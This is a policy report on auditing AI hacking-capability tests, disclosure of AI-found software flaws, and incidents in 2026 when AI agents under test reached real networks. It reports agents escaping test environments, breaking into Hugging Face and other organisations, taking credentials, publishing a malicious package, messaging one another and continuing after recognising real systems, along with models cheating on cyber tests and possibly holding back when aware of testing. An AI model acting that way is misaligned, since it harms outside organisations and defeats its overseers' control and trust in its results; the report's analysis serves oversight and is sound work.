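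It isn't obvious that a threshold should depend on a model's success rate. An attacker who fails can often try again, and a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. For many purposes, then, one genuine success is enough to show that the danger exists. Ten failures in ten attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%.

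Extra runs on one cyber range can't show how a model would do on a different network, so AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the results from its larger set of short tasks.

### From the old range to a harder one

Changing the cyber range can change which models a threshold separates. A threshold based on The Last Ones might have put GPT-5.6 Sol, which led that range in July, in the same class as both Astra models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished.

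The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate systems for corporate, management and research accounts, and the model has to gain administrative control over the research computers. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says this one had none.

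AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If expert designers can misjudge a test's difficulty by that much, a regulator risks the same mistake by using a single cyber range to define extreme capability in law.

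The result has an important flaw, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login details, but started from a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker had already got inside. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for what the models did once inside, since a larger budget or a better harness might improve it. But the results don't show that the models could have broken in from outside, because the error partly removed that step.

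AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protection for technical reasons, and no security team was watching the network. Active defenders can make a large difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked several simulated networks and succeeded 41% to 100% of the time when nobody defended the networks. When other AI agents defended them, the success rate fell to 0% to 55%. On one network, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 computers.

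Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, for these reasons, the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened real-world systems, while Zero Energy is one simulated network. The result supports OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical, but it could not have settled the question alone.

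### The Firefox exploit test

Anthropic's Firefox test had far more runs than AISI's ranges, but its headline score was still fragile. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic sorted the resulting crashes into 50 categories and gave them to Mythos Preview. In each of 250 trials, five per category, the model had to start from one category and build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another folder.

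Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in another 29. The exact 95% confidence interval for the full success rate is about 66% to 78%, but it accounts only for chance variation between trials, not for the choice of bugs. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. *Section 3*, an online rendering of the system card's cyber chapter, gives the values from the charts and shows that full success fell to 4.4%, far below the interval, when Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs.

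Both figures are useful. An attacker with many unrepaired flaws needs only one good one, and Mythos Preview was very good at picking it out. If Mozilla had already repaired the two best bugs, the same attacker would usually have failed to gain full control. The model gained at least partial control in 84.0% of trials in the first test and 85.2% in the second, so a threshold based on partial control would have missed the drop in full control.

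Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, did better without the two easiest bugs. It gained at least partial control in 12.0% of trials, compared with 4.4% in the original test. Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising and wasted its time on them because it couldn't turn them into exploits. The 12.0% isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 4.4%, which excludes partial control.

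The test was also easier than attacking a real browser, because the exploits ran against Firefox's JavaScript engine in a container without the browser's sandbox. When Opus 4.6 produced a few exploits under similar conditions, Anthropic acknowledged that Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. The 72.4% therefore measures success at one stage of an attack, not how often Mythos Preview could take over a user's computer.

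Counting rules can change a score in the same way. ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark, has 898 repaired flaws, and the model has two hours to exploit each one and capture a hidden string. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 strings, but only 157 through the flaw the testers intended. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. Mythos Preview therefore captured about six times as many strings as Opus 4.6 in total, but about ten times as many through the intended flaw. The intended-flaw count is a better measure of skill with a particular flaw, but someone defending a network would care more about the total.

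### Harness, budget and version

A test always measures a model together with its harness, which includes at least the tools the tester gives it and the decision about when to stop. Financial firms in the FCA's September review found that the harness mattered more than the model. Mozilla's success with Firefox came from both better models and much better ways of running them, according to PPC Land. If a good harness improves customers' results that much, it presumably does the same for attackers, and a tester with a basic harness will underestimate what attackers could do.

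On ExploitBench, for example, only one model apart from Mythos Preview reached the top level, with 2 of the 41 flaws, and it needed a proprietary harness to do so. Some benchmarks deal with this by running every model under the same conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) connects harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to the same networks, with the same prompts and step limits. That makes comparisons fair, but a shared step limit may still be too low to show what any of the models could do. Results on AgentCyberRange were also unstable when its researchers repeated the runs.

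The token budget has a large effect on test results. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. At the prices it paid for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that is about two dollars per attempt, much less than a criminal would spend on a valuable target. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the cap, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. On the ranges, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. A claim that a model "cannot" complete an attack should therefore state how many tokens the tester allowed.

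Measuring cost can also reveal progress that doesn't show up in the success rate. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model needed about 15 hours instead of 43. The two models would score the same against a threshold based only on success, although the newer one could attack more than twice as many networks for the same money.

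Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results from an early version. The version that went to Project Glasswing's partners was much stronger. AISI's first published results, from April, also came from a weaker version than the one vetted companies were using. An audit that made the same mistake would have let people use a stronger version than the one it approved.

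### Cheating, test awareness and worn-out tasks

A model can also score well without the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI checked how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in cyber tests that required finding hidden strings. The Decoder reports that all five tried to cheat, using workarounds or prohibited actions in 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. An automatic marker that checks only for the correct string would count a successful cheat as a pass. Someone has to read the logs and decide whether the model found an unexpected weakness in the target, which is real hacking, or exploited a mistake in the test.

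Test awareness could distort scores in the other direction. A range has no real employees and little of the clutter that builds up on an office network, so a capable model may work out that the network is artificial. It could then hold back, for example if its training had led it to expect restrictions after a high score. AISI's spring reports on Mythos Preview contain no estimate of this effect. Reading the model's reasoning may help, although a model hiding its ability might also hide its reasons. A success is again easier to interpret than a failure, because a model cannot fake an exploit that works.

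Tasks also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in each of ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that such puzzles may generally be close to saturation, the point at which the best models get nearly everything right. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not by how much.

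RAND, an American research organisation, also saw one model use the progress another model had made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning about half-repaired systems, but it also means that testers should rebuild the target from scratch after every run.

Another problem with public tasks is that later models may train on their solutions. One remedy is to test models on events that happened after their training. To test attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Cheng and colleagues used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training data cutoff of any model tested. But few recent cases were available, and they scored the test by the total value of the simulated thefts, so one contract holding a lot of money could affect the result more than several holding little.

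### Secret and public tests

Developers can't easily train for secret tasks, but public benchmarks quickly become too easy. In May, Mythos Preview reached the top level on about half of ExploitBench's flaws. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by September.

Mistakes in tests are common, and outsiders can find them when a test is public. Anthropic found that its own grading of Cybench had rejected some correct answers. AISI disclosed a router error in Zero Energy, which let readers judge the result. Nobody outside government could catch a similar error in the NSA's classified benchmark.

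A tester that keeps its current tasks secret could still publish its scoring rules and retired tasks. Before testing, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of its current tasks and pass mark, as Carlini and colleagues do for flaws they can't yet disclose. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. The tester could therefore prove afterwards that it hadn't changed the tasks or pass mark to suit the result.

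New tasks may also become easier to make. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes AI agents that combine known flaws into simulated networks, then carry out the whole attack to check that it works. About 62% of the networks passed this check, leaving 1,148 networks with 287 different attack routes. An auditor could generate a fresh set for each test. A model might still recognise the individual flaws, but it couldn't have memorised the route between them. Generated networks would supplement hand-built ranges like Zero Energy well, but they wouldn't replace tests on software with unknown flaws.

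### Criteria for a sound test, and who could meet them

The evidence supports some fairly definite requirements for a capability test.

| Requirement | Reason | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A pass rule set in advance, and enough runs to support it | Ten runs cannot reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one | Any auditor with enough money for computing |
| Many different tasks, with separate results for each | Two bugs accounted for almost all the Firefox exploits | Public institutes and academic groups that pool their tasks |
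| A full statement of the model version, harness, budget, human help and active defences | Each of these can change the score | Any auditor, with the developer's cooperation |
| Tasks that the model and its developer have not seen | Models may remember answers, and developers can train for known tests | Security agencies, public institutes and specialist firms |
| Strong elicitation, with larger budgets until the score stops rising | AISI's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens | Specialist firms and security agencies, with the developer's help |
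| A human check of the logs | Some models cheated in more than a tenth of their runs | Any skilled outsider who can see the full record |
| A new test after a significant change to the model or harness | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one had not | Developers, or evaluators working inside the companies |

No single kind of auditor is well placed to meet all of these. Developers can test every version but can't easily set themselves unseen tasks. The NSA can build realistic secret targets, but under current rules outsiders can't check its work, and testing close to release leaves it little time to repeat tests. Judging by public work, AISI has come closest. It builds its own ranges and publishes its mistakes, but it needs more runs, more ranges and secure access to new models. Private firms such as Irregular could supply many of the extra tests, if developers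 can't drop a firm for an unwelcome result. These firms also lack a settled way to score long attacks, and the scheme in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* is still at version 0.5.

ExploitBench suggests one way to divide the work. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. For secret tasks, an outside evaluator working inside the company could run the test, so that the developer never saw the tasks. The evaluator could repeat the test whenever the model changed.

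Even a test that met every requirement would justify adding safeguards more easily than waiving them. A regulator could reasonably require stricter controls as soon as a model completes one unseen, well-defended range within a stated budget and a human reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat. Exempting a model would take much more evidence. To be 95% confident that its success rate on a single range is below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. The result would still apply only to that range, harness and model version.

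## How the flaws these systems find are checked, disclosed and repaired

A capability test ends when the model finds or exploits a flaw, but people who use the flawed software remain at risk until they install a fix. Until then, the model's developer may hold a detailed description of how to break into their systems, and a thief who copied it could use it without the model. An audit of the model alone would miss this risk. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had recorded almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them.

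### From suspected flaw to repair

Anthropic publishes a running count of what its models find in open-source projects. The totals below cover findings of every severity between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings | Share, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| Models recorded a candidate | 37,966 | |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
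| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Maintainers received a report after that review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Maintainers received a report without a review | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 | 71% of all 5,087 reports |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 | 12% of all 5,087 reports |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has recorded but nobody has checked yet. Six outside firms reproduce the candidates that Anthropic sends them, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. The 94% figure can't be applied to candidates the firms haven't seen, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high-severity. The figure also includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix.

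The firms are not keeping up. In May they had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By November they had reviewed more than three times as many, but the number of unreviewed candidates had grown by half, from 21,119 to 31,590.

The flaws that the firms have confirmed but Anthropic has not reported are a smaller group and probably a more dangerous one. An expert has already reproduced each flaw, so a thief could skip most of the work, and the maintainers don't know they have anything to fix. The table shows 4,147 more confirmed flaws than reported ones. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

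In May, too, maintainers had repaired few of the reported flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that they had received 530 reports of high- or critical-severity flaws and had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. That figure leaves out less serious flaws, so it can't be compared with November's 12%. Anthropic explained that most reports were recent, that some projects make repairs without announcing them, and that maintainers were overloaded. Six months later, the first reason is weaker, at least for the older reports.

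The count stops at the maintainer's repair, which Anthropic acknowledges may not be widely installed. Some Debian users were still waiting for the repair to curl's encryption flaw weeks after the repaired version came out.

### Organisations that repair their own code

Repairs seem to go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The 271 includes only flaws that Mozilla fixed, so it shows how much a well-staffed team can repair for one release but is not a repair rate. Anthropic reported that business customers had repaired more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, its scanning product. It attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own code instead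 of waiting for volunteers.

The British government has tried the same approach on code published by its departments. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine organisations built their own harnesses around frontier models. In a month, the teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. One flaw was in the automation around a digital service. If an outsider posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change, the system would run part of the comment as a command, which might have exposed the passwords and keys stored there.

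Staff repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some findings were already known and had other protections in place. One team had an agent challenge each finding in several stages, but a person still checked every line before passing the finding on.

CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reported on 1 December that the programme, Project Dromos, had covered 18 departments. According to *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026), parliamentary papers give a total of 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories over two pilots, so the figure probably includes the first 407. The government again said that departments had fixed every critical flaw, but it did not give a separate repair rate for the less serious ones, which attackers can still combine.

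By far the largest total comes from Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explains that this figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October. Anthropic's public records cover only its own scanning, so outsiders can examine only a small part of what it attributes to the programme. The survey figures don't show whether the partners have repaired most of the 129,000, though they may well have, since much of the code is theirs.

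### Checking Anthropic's figures from outside

The public records include a ledger of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic posts a cryptographic hash for each one and publishes the details when the disclosure period ends, so that anyone can check them against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the hash. The ledger may give an earlier date for the finding, but that date comes from the company's own records, and a match doesn't confirm it.

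In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His figures cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, not the flaws that Glasswing partners found. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 (10.5%) had reached the ledger, which showed 202 (0.8%) as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes on the same date. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, which might explain part of the difference, but an auditor would expect the two records to agree.

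Garrity also doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because a withdrawn entry may have been a valid finding, and a valid flaw can wait months for a repair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company withdraws an entry if the finding was wrong, but also if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit to the details produces a new hash.

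His comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Earlier in the year, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated critical or high, and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so neither group represents all of Anthropic's findings. Still, both results suggest that the models often rate severity too high, which is a problem when overworked maintainers rely on severity to decide what to read first.

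The ledger also listed 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had evidently found those flaws, or removed them by accident. Criminals could also independently find some of the flaws not yet reported, so delaying a report leaves users exposed even if the developer keeps its store of flaws secure.

Security researcher Bruce Schneier criticized Anthropic's earlier report, complaining that the company refused to release details and "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses his complaint, and Anthropic publishes its corrections. In November, the company lowered three totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated its other findings. But Anthropic both keeps the ledger and decides when to correct it.

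### Three disclosure policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report flaws privately first, but they differ on how long they then give the software's maker to fix them. In June 2025, OpenAI published its policy for flaws in other companies' software. Google's best-known policy is that of Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers. The policy also covers Big Sleep, an AI agent the team developed with Google DeepMind.

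| Developer | Deadline | Check before reporting | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days; if a repair comes sooner, about 45 days after the repair | Outside firms or its own staff, except where it reports directly | Hashes at first, and details after the deadline |
| OpenAI | None by default | OpenAI validates its findings | Details at a time that depends on the case |
| Google | 90 days; if a repair comes in time, 30 days after the repair | A human expert reviews Big Sleep's findings | The product's name and the deadline within a week of the report, and details later |

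OpenAI sets no fixed deadline because, it says, rigid timetables put pressure on developers. This is considerate towards volunteers, but a large company could use the extra time to postpone an awkward repair. A deadline prevents that, though it can also make flaws public before anyone has had time to fix them. This could happen on a large scale, since by Anthropic's figures 12% of the reported flaws had been repaired by November.

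Google's early notice is a useful compromise. Users learn that a product has a reported flaw and when the deadline falls, but attackers get no technical details. An auditor could use the notices to calculate how long ago each flaw was reported without asking Google.

In practice, the disclosure deadline starts when the maintainer hears about the flaw, so a developer can meet every deadline while holding thousands of unreported findings. A separate limit on the time between finding a flaw and reporting it would reduce that backlog more than a shorter deadline for maintainers would.

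### Reports without human review

AI reports were already a problem for maintainers before Mythos existed. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described volunteers whose inboxes were filling with reports from AI agents, many of which lacked specific details. Reports from the best systems, at least, have since improved. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* says that Mythos-based scans of two of its projects were specific and well reasoned enough to be valuable. But the foundation notes that anyone can now run a capable model on some code and forward whatever it produces.

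Good reports also take time to handle. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its reporting so that they can design repairs, and Anthropic says a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. The Atlantic Council (2026) argued in June that AI companies were finding flaws faster than anyone could sort them and needed to do more to help.

Anthropic responded in October by making human review optional. Its OSS Scanner sends reports straight from the model to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human capacity as the bottleneck, since the company's reviewers had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It argues that maintainers who know their own code can judge a report faster than an outside firm can, and that a real flaw should not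 have to wait until the firm reaches it.

Penetration testers checked 97 high- or critical-severity findings that an early version of the scanner had made in 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now considers Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He says a working exploit helps most because an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately.

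The results outside that test look more mixed. By the launch, Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). A month later, its dashboard counted 3,225, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. If the two figures cover the same reports, about a third of the reports maintainers received were redundant or wrong, compared with 12 of the 97 in the test. At curl, most of the scanner's findings were genuine but ordinary bugs.

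To limit the burden, Anthropic requires projects to apply and lets them pause the reports and tell the scanner which kinds of attack matter to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic validates the flaw later. These terms are fair to a well-staffed project but don't help smaller projects that cannot keep up, whose flaws stay in the slower queue. The scanner also moves the work of checking from firms that Anthropic engages to maintainers, who are often volunteers, so an auditor should count the time maintainers spend on false or duplicate reports as well as the number of flaws they repair.

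### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

If several AI companies scan the same project, its maintainers may receive the same flaw several times. To address this, the White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, a clearinghouse required by section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that choose to take part, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). They are meant to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute repairs.

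According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle's software screens AI-assisted reports and checks for duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, an existing online platform where the person who found a flaw and the maker of the software can work on it together. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates VINCE for the government. People can still submit ordinary reports directly to VINCE, and Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) notes that they may stay anonymous.

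Reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair one. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that, at the launch, the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the scheme to help organisations decide what to repair first. That help would be useful, but the larger problem is the shortage of maintainers to make repairs, which sorting reports does not solve.

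A company that reports a flaw in its own product also creates a dated record that it knew about the flaw, which customers might use in a lawsuit if the repair came late. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability, regulators and disclosure when they share information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq were also not certain that the act covered everything Gold Eagle does, and suggested that government contracts might have to provide similar protection.

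A clearinghouse that works well will also hold details of many serious, unrepaired flaws from many companies in one place. That would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. American agencies might want to use the flaws as well, since one of the three departments in charge includes the NSA.

### Flaws that governments keep

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies involved, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments and the CIA. The agencies weigh the flaw's value for espionage, law enforcement or military operations against the danger to users, businesses and foreign relations if somebody else exploits it.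 If they can't agree, a review board votes, and an agency that objects can appeal. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. Its public report did not include the number it still held, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses.

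AI creates two difficulties for this process. A board that discusses flaws individually could not handle thousands of them, and would need a rule for choosing which to discuss. The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with private or foreign partners from the usual review, and agencies report those flaws to the board's chair. A confidentiality agreement between the NSA and an AI developer might fall under that exemption.

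China's government gets access to flaws earlier. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products there have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. People who find flaws may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023 concluded that the ministry shares its reports with bodies including China's civilian intelligence service.

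The rule complicates coordinated disclosure. If Anthropic privately tells a Chinese router manufacturer about a flaw, it should expect the Chinese government to know within two days, probably before there is a repair. Staying silent would leave the router's users exposed for longer, so reporting is usually still the better choice. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also has short reporting deadlines, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.)

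### Criteria an auditor could apply

An auditor could start with the following criteria.

| Criterion | What to measure | Who checks it now |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | Share of reports that maintainers reject as wrong, with duplicates listed separately | For Anthropic, the firms it engages; maintainers for unreviewed reports |
| Severity accuracy | How often the developer's rating matches the maintainer's | Garrity, from Anthropic's ledger |
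| Age of unreported flaws | Days from confirmation to report, including the oldest case | No known outsider |
| Completeness | Whether a sample of findings from the scan logs also appears in the developer's records | No known outsider |
| Security of the store | Who can read unrepaired flaws, what the access logs show, and whether testers can break in | No known outsider |
| Burden on maintainers | Reports waiting at each project, and whether the developer slows down on request | Maintainers, each for their own project |
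| Repair and installation | Share of reported flaws with a repair after 90 days, and how many users have it | Anthropic counts repairs; Ubuntu, Debian and others track single flaws in their own systems |

An auditor would have to apply several of these together. A developer could achieve an excellent false-report rate by reporting only its most certain findings, or clear its backlog in a week by sending everything to volunteers. A good first rule would limit how long a developer may hold a confirmed flaw before reporting it. Because an expert has already checked these flaws, the rule wouldn't push developers to send out unreviewed findings. The same rule could apply to Gold Eagle, with an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office checking the dates.

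## Who answers when a system or its test breaks into real networks

Between April and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations while taking cybersecurity tests that those organisations had no part in. In late July, agents that Britain's AISI was testing also tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody had told the models to attack outsiders. They were trying to solve the kind of exercises that any auditor of hacking ability would use, so auditors, like developers, need to know who answers for the damage.

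The table lists the main cases. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

| Models and targets | Who ran the test | Who found the breach | When the public heard | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face (11–13 July) | OpenAI | Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Both companies; CrowdStrike, a security firm; staff from METR and Redwood |
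| Anthropic's, at three organisations (from April) | Anthropic, in Irregular's test environment | Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI's and Meta's, at one outside service each (May) | Irregular | Irregular says it told the developers | By 7 August | Irregular |
| Google's, at three companies (May) | Irregular | Irregular, which told Google | 18 September | Irregular |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, aimed at people and projects online (25–28 July) | AISI | AISI | First week of August | AISI |

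### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages through an internal server. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server, got online and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They took four private code repositories and some credentials while looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

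Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own network led staff to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face therefore learned who was responsible nine days after the first break-in. It might have worked this out anyway, since the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence.

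OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again within a day.

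In June the alert worked and a person let the run continue, so better detection alone would not have prevented the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites over the summer, and it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

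### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. The exercises used an environment from Irregular, the private testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

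In the most serious case, four runs took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and published its findings a week later. That was quick, but the earliest breach dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and might never have known without the review.

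Irregular's environment led to similar breaches by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular said that all four companies' cases were the same issue and that it told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anthropic says it found its own cases and told Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic's message led Irregular to warn the others, but the order of events is unclear from these accounts.

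Google said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal reported its case in September. *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on the Guardian's, says Google thought an announcement unnecessary because its model had done no damage. Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew, and that the model had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real system. Those are reasonable grounds for treating the incident as minor, but Google was assessing itself, and nobody outside the company could check its claims.

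Irregular also disclosed little. When Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked in early August whether any other clients had the same problem, the firm replied that its investigation was continuing and that it couldn't go into details. Irregular later said it had already told Google by the time it gave that reply.

Constantin concludes that the breaches were largely a failure to manage a supplier, rather than four companies separately losing control of their models. The four developers' cases at Irregular share one faulty environment, so the incidents in the table come from three separate set-ups. The Irregular cases also show the risk of relying on a few specialist testers, since one firm's mistake can affect most of the industry.

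But the open connection doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four of its runs and carried on. A newer research model stopped after identifying its target as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. It also accepts that it could have checked the connection and watched the runs itself. By October, four Claude models had breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

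### AISI's tests with live internet access

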